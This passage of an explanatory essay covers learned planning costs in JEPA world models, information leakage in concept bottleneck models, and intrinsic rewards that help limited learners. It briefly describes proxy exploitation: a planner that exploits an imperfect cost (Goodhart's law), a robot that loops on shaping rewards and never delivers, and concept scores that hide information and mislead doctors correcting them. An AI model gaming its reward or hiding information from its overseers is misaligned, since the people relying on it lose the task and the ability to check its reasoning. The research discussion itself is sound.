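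A different encoder provides clearer evidence of a wall problem. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) planned in a similar two-room world with features from I-JEPA, which was trained on general images. When the wall blocked the straight path to the goal, planning by latent distance succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials. They then trained a small network to adjust the latents for scoring, using the order of images in successful runs that started near the goal at first and then gradually farther away. With the encoder and world model unchanged, success in the blocked trials rose to 22 of 23, and overall success rose from 54% to 98%.

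### Costs applied to imagined states

When Singh tried the two replacement objectives on the original released weights, their ranking reversed. Planning with decoded position reached 70% of the distant goals and planning with the estimate of steps reached 34%, both above the 14% for latent distance.

His explanation is that imagined latents can drift from the real ones he trained the step estimator on. When one of the two latents was imagined, the estimator's average error rose by only 3% with his own model, from 12.5 to 12.9 steps, but by 74% with the released model, from 10.4 to 18.0. A simple linear formula tends to degrade more gently than a neural network on unfamiliar inputs.

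Singh also retrained the estimator on imagined latents, which cut its error on them to 8.2 steps. That is lower than the 12.9 steps with the model that reached 98% of goals, yet planning after this retraining reached only 34%. The average error on imagined states therefore can't fully explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the retraining used states imagined from recorded actions, while a planner tries thousands of other sequences and keeps the ones with the lowest cost. This would be the extremal form of Goodhart's law, but Singh didn't test it.

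### A better estimate of progress on Push-T

Training a cost function to predict step counts can also make it worse for manipulation. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, added this training to LeWorldModel. Their cost function learned to predict the number of steps from one image to another in the same demonstration. Its output could differ by direction, since undoing an action may be harder than doing it. They also trained it to give high values for pairs of images from different demonstrations.

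On the block-pushing task Push-T, the learned cost had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of steps between images, compared with 0.65 for latent distance. But planning with the learned cost succeeded in 69.0% of trials, while planning with latent distance succeeded in 86.0%.

These pairs of numbers come from different models. The 0.65 is from the original LeWorldModel, while both success rates are from one checkpoint with the new training, which also improved latent distance. The fairer comparison is the average correlation over three retrained models, which was 0.91 for the learned cost and 0.79 for latent distance. The learned cost was still the more accurate measure of progress and still gave much worse plans, but its advantage in accuracy was less than half the difference between the first pair of numbers.

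Bai and Xiong counted failures before and after the agent touched the block. Out of 50 trials, the learned cost failed an average of 14.3 times after contact and 1.3 times before. Latent distance failed 6.0 times after contact and never before. They conclude that success after contact depends on fine control of the block's position and angle, and that a measure of progress is too coarse for this.

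This makes sense because a correlation over all pairs mostly reflects images that are many steps apart. Two final outcomes might be a single step apart in a demonstration, with the block 15° off in one and 25° off in the other. If the task allows an error of 20°, only the first is a success, but swapping the two would hardly change the correlation. But even among pairs near the end of a demonstration, the learned cost ranked steps better, at 0.87 against 0.75. So finer timing alone might not be enough, since the number of steps doesn't directly measure the block's position and angle.

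Using the learned cost first and switching to latent distance once the agent was close to the block raised success to just 77.6%. A gradual switch reached 84.0%, still no better than latent distance throughout. Switching should have worked well if the only trouble came after contact, so Bai and Xiong infer that the planner needs latent distance during the whole search. A bad approach might also cause failures that appear only later, such as when the agent arrives on the wrong side of the block.

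In two tasks without such contact, the learned cost did slightly better than latent distance on the same model. It succeeded 100% of the time against 99% in TwoRoom, and 97% against 95% in Reacher, where a two-part arm has to match a pose. The goals were only 25 steps away, so latent distance had little opportunity to fail. The Reacher result also depended on including the average cost along the imagined path when scoring plans. When the planner scored only the final state, a single run with the learned cost succeeded 74% of the time, against 86% for the original LeWorldModel.

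On a task that involves moving a cube, the training was useful even though the learned cost wasn't. Planning with latent distance succeeded 82.2% of the time with the retrained model and 68.0% with the original.

### Following the latents' own shape

Another way to improve the cost is to keep the latents as they are and measure distance along the surface they form. This distance can be longer than the straight line between two latents, as a road over a mountain is longer than a tunnel through it. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, from October 2026, describes a method that treats the latents of 5,000 training images as points on a map. It links two points if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and the cost of an imagined outcome is the length of the shortest linked path to the goal.

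The change improved success on all four tasks tested, without retraining the world model. The table gives results for the most distant goals, which were 75 steps away in TwoRoom and 100 in the other tasks, with 300 trials per task and three runs of the planner for each.

| Task | Latent distance | Distance along the links |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 80.6% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | 34.8% | 50.6% |
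| Push-T | 12.8% | 27.9% |

Training each world model two more times gave similar improvements, so this is stronger evidence than Singh's that the cost function was the main problem in TwoRoom. To check whether the method worked merely by keeping imagined outcomes close to the training data, the researchers kept the same map but replaced the path lengths with direct distances between its points. In TwoRoom, success with the most distant goals fell from 94.6% to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from following the links.

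A few wrong links can undo much of this. One of the additional maps had two links that passed through the wall. For goals whose shortest path used them, the planner succeeded 16% of the time, versus 96% for the other goals in that set. The map might have looked accurate on average, but the planner used its worst links whenever they were on the shortest path.

### When perfect predictions make plans worse

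The same researchers replaced the learned predictions with exact ones. For every sequence that the planner considered, they ran the simulator and encoded the real outcome. These are the results for TwoRoom, from 100 trials at each distance:

| Steps to goal | Latent distance, learned predictions | Latent distance, exact predictions | Distance along the links, learned predictions | Distance along the links, exact predictions |
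|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |

When the planner minimized latent distance, perfect predictions made it slightly worse at every goal distance. At 25 steps, the planner with exact predictions lost 11 trials that it had won with learned ones, and won 3 that it had lost. The p-value is about 0.06, so the effect could still be chance, but in all 11 lost trials the agent stopped beside the doorway, where moving on towards the goal would at first have increased the latent distance. The researchers suggest that the learned predictions sometimes underestimated this increase, so the agent went through.

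Errors in the model's predictions may have partly cancelled errors in the cost, so correcting the predictions exposed the errors in the cost. With the better cost, exact predictions never hurt performance, and in the hardest TwoRoom trials they removed the last failures. They also helped when the cost was latent distance, in five of six tests on the cube and Push-T tasks. Improving a model can therefore lower performance while its cost is still wrong, but that is hardly a reason to aim for low accuracy.

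Even with exact predictions and the better cost, planning often failed in the manipulation tasks, including in 64% of the trials with the most distant goals on Push-T. The researchers think contact is part of the reason. A gripper can lift a cube it is touching but not one a few millimetres away, yet images of the two situations may have nearly the same latent.

### Information that hardly affects the cost

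Why would latent distance be so poor when a simple formula can read the agent's position from the same latents? Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, give an example. Suppose a latent has n independent numbers, and k of them encode the position perfectly. If those k numbers have a spread of α and the others a spread of 1, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance between positions is

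α²√k / √(n − k + α⁴k)

If 2 of a latent's 192 numbers encode position and all 192 have equal spread, the correlation is only 0.10. Tripling the spread of those two numbers raises it to 0.68, although the position is perfectly readable in both cases. Real latents aren't this simple, since in TwoRoom the whole image depends on the agent's position. But LeWorldModel's extra training term pushes the latents towards equal spread in every direction.

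Hu and colleagues trained one version of LeWorldModel so that distances between latents matched differences in the task's real state, such as the position and angle of a block. For comparison, they trained another version to make that state easier to read from the latents. The table gives average success over five search budgets.

| Task | Original | Matched distances | More readable state |
|---|---|---|---|
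| TwoRoom | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% |
| PointMaze | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% |
| Push-T | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |

On Push-T, making the state more readable worked about as well as matching distances. It did little in TwoRoom and seems to have hurt slightly in PointMaze, a navigation task. So a latent can contain more accurate information without improving the plans.

Training for prediction can also remove the information altogether. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWorldModel on scenes with a small pusher and several small objects. The model had solved 98% of Push-T trials, but on these scenes it succeeded in 3 of 1,200. Neither the pusher nor the objects could be located from its latents. The encoder determines what the model has to predict, and leaving out a few small moving things raises the average prediction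 error very little.

Strohm and colleagues added a training task in which a small network predicted the action from two successive latents. This forced the encoder to represent whatever the action had changed, and success rose to 35%. When they shuffled the actions so that the extra task taught nothing, success stayed at 0.3%. Low prediction error had hidden the problem because the latents barely changed. Comparing that error with the error from assuming that nothing moves, as Singh did, would have revealed the problem.

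### Which accuracy, and on which states

The accuracy tests in these experiments mostly used recorded or rendered images. Singh measured the accuracy of predictions after recorded actions and compared costs with straight-line distance. Bai and Xiong measured how well a cost ranked steps in demonstrations. Planning more specifically requires that, among the outcomes the planner predicts from its current position, those with the lowest cost are the closest to completing the task.

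Even a very high correlation guarantees little about that choice. Hu and colleagues proved a bound for a planner that picks the cheapest of M outcomes. If its predictions are perfect and the cost has a correlation of ρ with the true distance to the goal, the chosen outcome can be worse than the best one by at most

2√(M(1 − ρ))

standard deviations of that distance. With 300 outcomes and a correlation of 0.99, this still allows a loss of 3.5 standard deviations. A guarantee of half a standard deviation would require a correlation of about 0.9998. These are worst cases, and typical losses should be much smaller.

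Testing a model on the planner's own candidate actions is more relevant, but the test must also measure something that matters for the task. Hu and colleagues checked whether the imagined outcomes of candidate actions ranked in the same order by cost as the real outcomes. In PointMaze, the original LeWorldModel's rankings agreed no better than chance, yet the agent reached about 81% of its goals. The check covered only 20 starting points and a single round of planning, whereas the agent could replan after each move. It also relied on the model's own latent cost, which may be a poor guide to the task.

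Singh ran into a simpler version of the problem. For three training runs, he tested planning in a low-resolution copy of TwoRoom that looked almost identical to the original. The agent did worse than one that moved at random, even though a formula could calculate the agent's position almost perfectly from the latents of images from the original environment. The encoder placed images from the copy 25 times farther from the training images than the training images were from one another.

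## Concept models whose intermediate labels must mean what they say

The numbers in a world model's latent usually have no assigned meanings. In a concept bottleneck model, the designer gives each intermediate number a human name, such as "black wings". Validity here means being faithful to that name, so the "black wings" number should carry information about black wings and nothing else. Enforcing this reduces accuracy only slightly when the named concepts are enough to work out the answer, but it can reduce accuracy a lot when they aren't.

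### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept model has two parts. The first maps an input, such as a photograph of a bird, to a score for each named concept. The second computes the answer, such as the species, from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to convert an ordinary neural network into such a model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training those units on labels provided by people.

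Intermediate labels let people check a concept model's reasoning and correct it. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in an x-ray for a bone spur, she can set the "bone spur" score to zero, and the second part of the model recomputes the severity of the arthritis from the corrected scores.

In joint training, both parts learn at once from

total loss = task loss + λ · concept loss

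The task loss measures errors in the answer, and the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the human labels. When λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 0, the model is an ordinary network. Raising λ forces the scores to match the labels more closely, even if this makes the answers worse. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training, where the first part learns only the concepts and the second part then learns from the first part's scores. In a third method, independent training, the second part learns from the human labels instead of the scores.

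Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the answer that the concept itself doesn't contain. None of these methods directly penalises leakage.

### A wing score that depends on the belly

Suppose a bird belongs to species A if it has at least two of three features: black wings, a pointed beak and a striped belly. Each feature occurs in half of all birds, independently of the others. The human labels cover only the wings and the beak. When a bird has both of these features or neither, they determine whether it belongs to species A. When it has just one, it belongs to species A only if its belly is striped, so a model that uses only the wings and beak is right half the time on these birds and at most 75% of the time overall.

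But the photograph also shows the belly, so the first part of the model can learn to shift the wing score slightly:

| Bird | Wing score |
|---|---|
| Black wings, striped belly | 0.9 |
| Black wings, plain belly | 0.7 |
| Other wings, striped belly | 0.3 |
| Other wings, plain belly | 0.1 |

The wing score is on the correct side of 0.5 for every bird, so the model's concept accuracy is perfect. If the beak score is simply 1 or 0, the second part can also classify every bird correctly, by choosing species A whenever

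wing score + 0.6 · beak score > 0.8

Correcting a score can make the model misclassify a bird. A bird with black wings, a blunt beak and a plain belly has a total of 0.7, so the model correctly rejects species A. If an expert confirms that the wings are black and sets the wing score to 1, the total rises to 1 and the model wrongly accepts species A. Replacing both scores with the true labels for every bird would lower accuracy from 100% to 75%.

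Whether leaking lowers the total loss depends on λ. With the usual logarithmic loss, the wing scores in the table add about 0.23 to the concept loss, while guessing on half the birds adds about 0.35 to the task loss, so leaking lowers the total if λ is below about 1.5. But scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 would carry the same information and add only 0.015 to the concept loss. Leaking would then lower the total loss for λ up to about 23, provided the second part learned weights large enough to pick up such small differences. So a higher λ makes leakage harder to exploit but doesn't rule it out.

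Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the leakage in a concept score as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the score, c is the true label and y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the bird example, H(y) is 1 bit. The true wing label provides 0.19 bits of information about the species and the wing score provides 0.5 bits, so the leakage is (0.5 − 0.19) / 1 = 0.31.

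Leakage can occur even if the task has no influence on the scores. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, made a dataset in which knowing the concept didn't help predict the answer. They trained a network on the concept alone and gave its scores to a second classifier, which found the right answer 85.6% of the time. The scores depended on how far each point lay from the boundary between the two concept values, and this distance was related to the answer. When they rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

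Rounding stops this kind of leakage, but it also removes legitimate information about uncertainty. In another of their datasets, the concept was ambiguous only for points with one of the two answers, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer. Accuracy was 99.7% with graded scores and 51.9% with rounded ones. They recovered most of the loss by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off and averaging the rounded scores. Accuracy rose to 95.2% on the ambiguous dataset and stayed at chance on the first dataset.

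### Little cost when the concepts are complete

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, using about 36,000 knee x-rays and ten clinical concepts. The other was to identify 200 bird species from about 12,000 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misclassified |
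|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Koh and colleagues concluded that overall there was no trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy. This holds for the x-rays, where the sequential model also matched the ordinary network with only a quarter of the data. For the birds, they acknowledged some trade-off. The joint model came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, but its λ was only 0.01. The two methods that didn't let the task shape the concepts were more than 6 points worse than the ordinary network.

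The bottleneck reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the concept models were trained on it against many backgrounds and were less likely to confuse the attribute with the background.

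Both tasks suited the method. Radiologists use the ten clinical concepts to assign the grade. For the birds, the researchers gave every member of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so the attributes completely described the species. Neither experiment tested what happens when an important concept is missing.

With most of the x-ray models, correcting just two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, but when λ was too low, at 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error.

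### The cost of a missing concept

Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets. To find out how much the remaining concepts revealed, they trained classifiers on the true labels:

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all true concepts | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (artificial numbers) | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
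| 3dshapes (simple 3D scenes) | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| CUB (the bird photographs) | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

TabularToy uses the same two-out-of-three rule as the example above, but its features tend to occur together, which makes the missing one easier to guess.

They then trained concept bottleneck models with low, intermediate and high values of λ. Removing concepts hardly affected task accuracy when λ was low, because leakage made up for the missing information, but it reduced accuracy when λ was high. The table shows that a model using only the remaining concepts would lose between 16 and 35 percentage points of accuracy, even if it predicted those concepts perfectly. Incomplete concept lists also led to more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

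A very high λ can lower task accuracy even when the concept list is complete. On TabularToy with all three concepts, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. The scores could have supported perfect accuracy, so the concept loss probably outweighed the task loss during training. Leakage did not fall to zero at any λ, and in some models it rose again at high values.

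Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise leakage directly by adding a third loss term that pulls each concept's score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. All black-winged birds should then have the same wing score, whatever their bellies look like. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which hides small differences between them.

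To test it, they withheld features that were relevant to the answer. The table shows task accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary concept bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot-arm scenes) | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

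Concept accuracy hardly changed. In the first two datasets, the task was to recognise an object's shape, which the named concepts predicted poorly. Shapes3D has four shapes, so 30.1% is little better than guessing, and the ordinary model's perfect score must have come almost entirely from leakage. On the three photograph datasets, the strong penalty lowered task accuracy by between 2 and 4 points.

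On Shapes3D, the weak penalty apparently left enough leakage for the model to solve the whole task, even though it cut the measured leakage about the withheld features from 18.1% to 2.5% with no loss of accuracy. If the concepts support only about 30% accuracy, a model that gets everything right must still be getting information about the shape from somewhere else.

### Why critics object to leakage

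Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its tumour-grade score, a doctor who reads that score gets a misleading explanation. If the doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation could also change for reasons unrelated to it.

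Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this completely. On 3dshapes, two models, trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both had perfect concept and task accuracy. Replacing all the concept scores with the true labels made no difference to the λ = 0.1 model but lowered the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy by 67 points. This is strong evidence that leakage can make corrections unreliable, even with a complete list of concepts.

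Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn their concepts from labels supplied by another AI model, in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* They found no strong correlation between concept accuracy and other measures of concept quality, including leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), however, found that the concepts its models detected well leaked less information about the task. Low concept accuracy may therefore be a useful warning of leakage or other problems, but a model with high accuracy may still have them.

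### The case for benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and people tend to value accuracy over interpretability. The paper argues for controlling where the extra information goes instead.

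The proposal divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes, C̄, and a residual that a correction leaves alone, R. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Y is the answer, X the input and C the true concepts. Ĉ₋ᵢ contains the representations of every concept except concept i, and C₋ᵢ contains the true values of those same concepts. The first condition requires the residual to contain everything useful in the input that the true concepts leave out. The second requires the changeable part for concept i to add as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

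Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding another task loss to training, computed after replacing the concept scores with the true labels. The model then has to answer well from the correct concepts and whatever the residual contains. Minimising this loss provably achieves sufficiency if corrections change only the concept part. The argument that training also produces localisation is less rigorous and relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

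The main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 attributes. The leaky model had 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed units, and the leak-free model came from independent training.

| | Leaky model with the extra loss | Leak-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (100 is perfect, 50 is chance) | 93.7 | 93.9 |

The leaky model also did better on average as experts corrected more of its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The leaky and leak-free models shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two leak-free models from different training runs. Without the extra loss, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model.

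Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can be harmful. Without the extra loss, some leaky models barely responded to corrections when the concept list was incomplete. The extra loss also can't preserve information that a correction overwrites. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, ordinary joint models trained with this loss started out more accurate than the leak-free model, but lost accuracy as experts corrected their concepts.

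Missing concepts probably account for less than the full 26-point gap in the main experiment. Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy using the true values of 22 bird attributes, though with a more flexible classifier. Much of the leak-free model's shortfall may therefore come from mistakes in predicting the attributes, which the unnamed units can help compensate for.

The experiment also gives little support for letting a wing score depend on the belly. The leaky model had separate units for extra information, much as the model in the bird example could have a third, unnamed score for the belly. The wing and beak scores could then exclude information about the belly, and correcting them would do no harm. The result supports adding an explicitly unnamed score, which is compatible with the critics' demand that a named score should mean what its name suggests.

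Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that explanations are incomplete with or without leakage, since a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. This seems to confuse explaining an answer with having the concepts needed to get it right. The named scores fully account for a leak-free model's answer, even if the answer is wrong because the model lacks a concept. When a model also has 500 unnamed units, the named scores account for only part of its answer. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment might care a great deal about that difference.

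### A separate channel for the missing information

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces CREAM, a model designed to be accurate while preserving the meaning of its concepts. The designer specifies which concepts may influence each possible answer, and the model blocks all other connections. An optional side channel supplies extra information to each answer. The whole channel is randomly switched off during training, so the model has to rely on the concepts where it can.

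One test of CREAM used pictures of clothing with ten classes and an incomplete list of eight concepts. The concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a classifier can't tell these apart even when it is given the true concepts. Such a classifier reaches 60% accuracy.

| Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | none |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | 91.2% | 96.7% |
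| CREAM without the side channel | 57.1% | 99.1% |
| CREAM with the side channel | 92.4% | 99.1% |

As experts corrected more concepts, the ordinary concept bottleneck's accuracy fell to about 60%, while the accuracy of CREAM with its side channel improved. The side channel's output varied widely for T-shirts and shirts but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts already identify. The side channel therefore seems to have supplied mostly information that the concepts lacked.

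However, people can't read the side channel, and about 35 points of the accuracy depend on it. Switching it off more often during training made the model rely more on its concepts and increased the gains from corrections, but slightly lowered task accuracy on the datasets with complete concepts.

### When meaning is worth some accuracy

In the earlier cases, designers wanted a reward model, subgoal or planning cost only for the performance it produced, so they had no reason to keep a stricter test that made the system worse at its task. Faithful concepts can be worth having even when they reduce accuracy, because they let people see what a decision depends on and overrule it. Somebody who only wants to identify a bird should prefer the model that is right 73% of the time to the one that is right 48% of the time. But a hospital might accept a few points less accuracy to get scores that its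 doctors can check and safely correct.

Almudévar and colleagues say that the drop in task accuracy under their strong penalty is not a bad result, because it shows that the model relies less on hidden information. That is fair for the 2 to 4 points lost on photographs, but a model that is right 30% of the time is useless for most purposes, even if its scores contain no hidden information. A cancer model with a faithful tumour grade could still recommend the wrong treatment if it has no information about whether the cancer has spread.

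Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concept labels before building the full model. If even the most flexible classifier isn't accurate enough, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and raising λ won't fix that. The designer can then look for the missing concept, or conclude that the available labels don't suit this kind of model. In the bird example, labelling the belly would raise the maximum accuracy of a leak-free model from 75% to 100%, so encoding information about the belly in the wing score would no longer help.

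## Why a limited learner may do better with an incorrect target

Several of the systems described so far learned or planned better with inaccurate rewards or predictions. One policy reached the best answer sooner when its reward undervalued a mediocre answer, and one planner did slightly worse when researchers replaced its faulty predictions with exact ones. Three general explanations for such results are much older than the experiments. One comes from reinforcement learning research around 2010. The other two come from economics and are a 1956 theorem about conditions that can't all be met and a theory of incentive pay from the early 1990s.

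### The designer's goal and the agent's reward

Most research on reinforcement learning takes it for granted that an agent's reward should express what its designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the two as separate objects. A fitness function F scores everything the agent does over its lifetime, and a reward function r is what the agent learns from. The optimal reward is

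r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the history that results when this particular agent learns from r in an environment drawn at random. Nothing in the definition requires r to resemble F. The best r depends on how the agent learns and how far it can plan, so two agents with the same goal may need different rewards.

Suppose the parcel robot stands at the closed end of a corridor, three moves from the desk. It can go one tile forwards or backwards, and reaching the desk earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip. The robot looks only one move ahead and picks at random when its options look equal. From the first two tiles, no single move earns anything, so the robot wanders until it is next to the desk. The trip takes seven moves on average. If the desk were 20 moves away, the average would be 381.

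We now add a reward of 0.1 for entering the next tile and 0.2 for entering the one after it. These rewards are incorrect, because a parcel halfway down the corridor is of no use to the person waiting for it. But they make every move forwards look better than a move back, so the robot arrives in three moves.

### Foraging for worms

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the idea on simulated agents with various limits. In one experiment, a bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it can't see a worm until it is standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

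The alternative reward combined eating with novelty. The novelty part was

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns 0, and returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9. The researchers searched for the weights that led to the most worms eaten, and the best were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. The table converts their averages into worms per 200,000 steps, the length of each of the 200 trials.

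| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Limited agent, true reward | about 2 |
| Random movement | 1,200 |
| Limited agent, best false reward | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 23,060 |

With the true reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if what it could currently see were all there was to know, so it could not work out that an empty corridor was a reason to try another. The novelty reward made it go round the corridors anyway, although its model was still useless for predicting where the worm was.

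Not every incorrect target helps, though. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent's fitness depended only on eating, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it had 75,000 steps to find food and water. They tried 3,240 rewards based on hunger and thirst. The best one penalised thirst, which had no direct effect on fitness. But only a narrow range of penalties beat the best reward that ignored thirst. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank so often that it neglected to eat.

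### What happens when the limits are removed

Sorg and colleagues also ran the worm task with a bird that could see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that didn't plan moved at random whatever its reward. No worm required planning more than eight steps ahead, so from eight steps upwards no other reward could beat the true one. At depths in between, the false rewards helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the case for a separate reward disappears as agents approach unlimited ability.

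They searched for a new reward at every depth, however, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent improves but keeps its old reward. The next table shows this for the corridor. It gives the number of moves to the desk when later rewards count very slightly less than earlier ones.

| Moves the robot looks ahead | True reward only | With the false rewards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 on average | 3 |
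| 2 | 4 on average | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | never arrives |

A robot that looks three moves ahead doesn't need the false rewards. If it gets them anyway, it reaches the tile beside the desk and compares two plans. Delivering at once earns 1, while stepping back, stepping forwards again and then delivering earns almost 1.3. It steps back and returns, then makes the same choice each time, so it never delivers.

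The main objection to an incorrect target is that a designer tunes it to today's learner, and it may fail when the learner gets better. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem, but it can't easily replace the bird's novelty reward. Shaping is meant to speed up learning of a policy that is already the best one under the true reward, whereas the bird has to keep exploring for as long as it lives.

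Changing the environment may do less harm than changing the agent. In another experiment, the bird's location sensor couldn't tell two spots in a dark room apart. The best reward penalised places where the bird's predictions kept failing, so the bird took a longer route and ate about six times as many worms as with the true reward. Sorg and colleagues then put the same kind of bird in a world where a large fan blew it away from the food. With the reward tuned for the dark room, it ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 with a reward tuned for the new world and 0.034 with the true reward. Rounding off the weights did no harm in either world. The two worlds are very similar, and they call this a small and preliminary illustration.

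### Learning the reward automatically

Trying thousands of rewards one by one is practical only for tiny problems. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proposed adjusting the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime, in whatever direction improves the designer's goal. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, developed a related method that can handle larger control problems. The designer supplies the true reward and a rough hint, such as a bonus for being near the goal. The agent learns from

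r(s, a) = f(s, a) + w₁ · true reward + w₂ · hint

where f is a learned correction for taking action a in situation s. An inner loop trains a policy on r. An outer loop then scores that policy on the true reward alone and changes f, w₁ and w₂ to improve the score. If the hint leads the agent astray, the outer loop can set w₂ to zero.

The outer loop also favours rewards that produce a good policy when the agent gives little weight to the future. Such rewards tend to show right away whether an action was good, which a short-sighted learner needs. Gupta and colleagues report consistently high performance on tasks from small worlds to high-dimensional control, even with misleading hints.

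An altered reward can make up for a flaw in the learning algorithm. Popular policy-gradient methods leave out a factor that should shrink the updates from later steps. Gupta and colleagues proved that, if the reward function is flexible enough, some altered reward makes the flawed update equal to the correct one. Repairing the algorithm later but keeping that reward would presumably overcorrect.

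These methods still need a measure of the true goal, because the outer loop depends on it. If every policy from the inner loop scores zero, the outer loop has no signal to learn from either. And if the "true" reward is itself a proxy, the search will find the reward whose trained policy best exploits that proxy.

### Correcting one of two errors

The repaired algorithm with its leftover reward is an instance of a much older problem in economics. In the standard model of perfect competition, an economy uses its resources as well as possible only if many conditions hold, such as every price being equal to the cost of making one more unit. Governments can never satisfy all of them, and Lipsey and Lancaster (1956), in *The General Theory of Second Best*, proved that satisfying as many as possible isn't necessarily best. When one condition fails and can't be repaired, meeting another may raise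 welfare or lower it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, repeat an example from Greenwald and Stiglitz. People with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires, so a government may do well to subsidise fire extinguishers. In an economy with no other distortions, the subsidy would be wasteful. Abolishing it while people remain insured would remove one distortion but leave nothing to offset their weak incentive to prevent fires.

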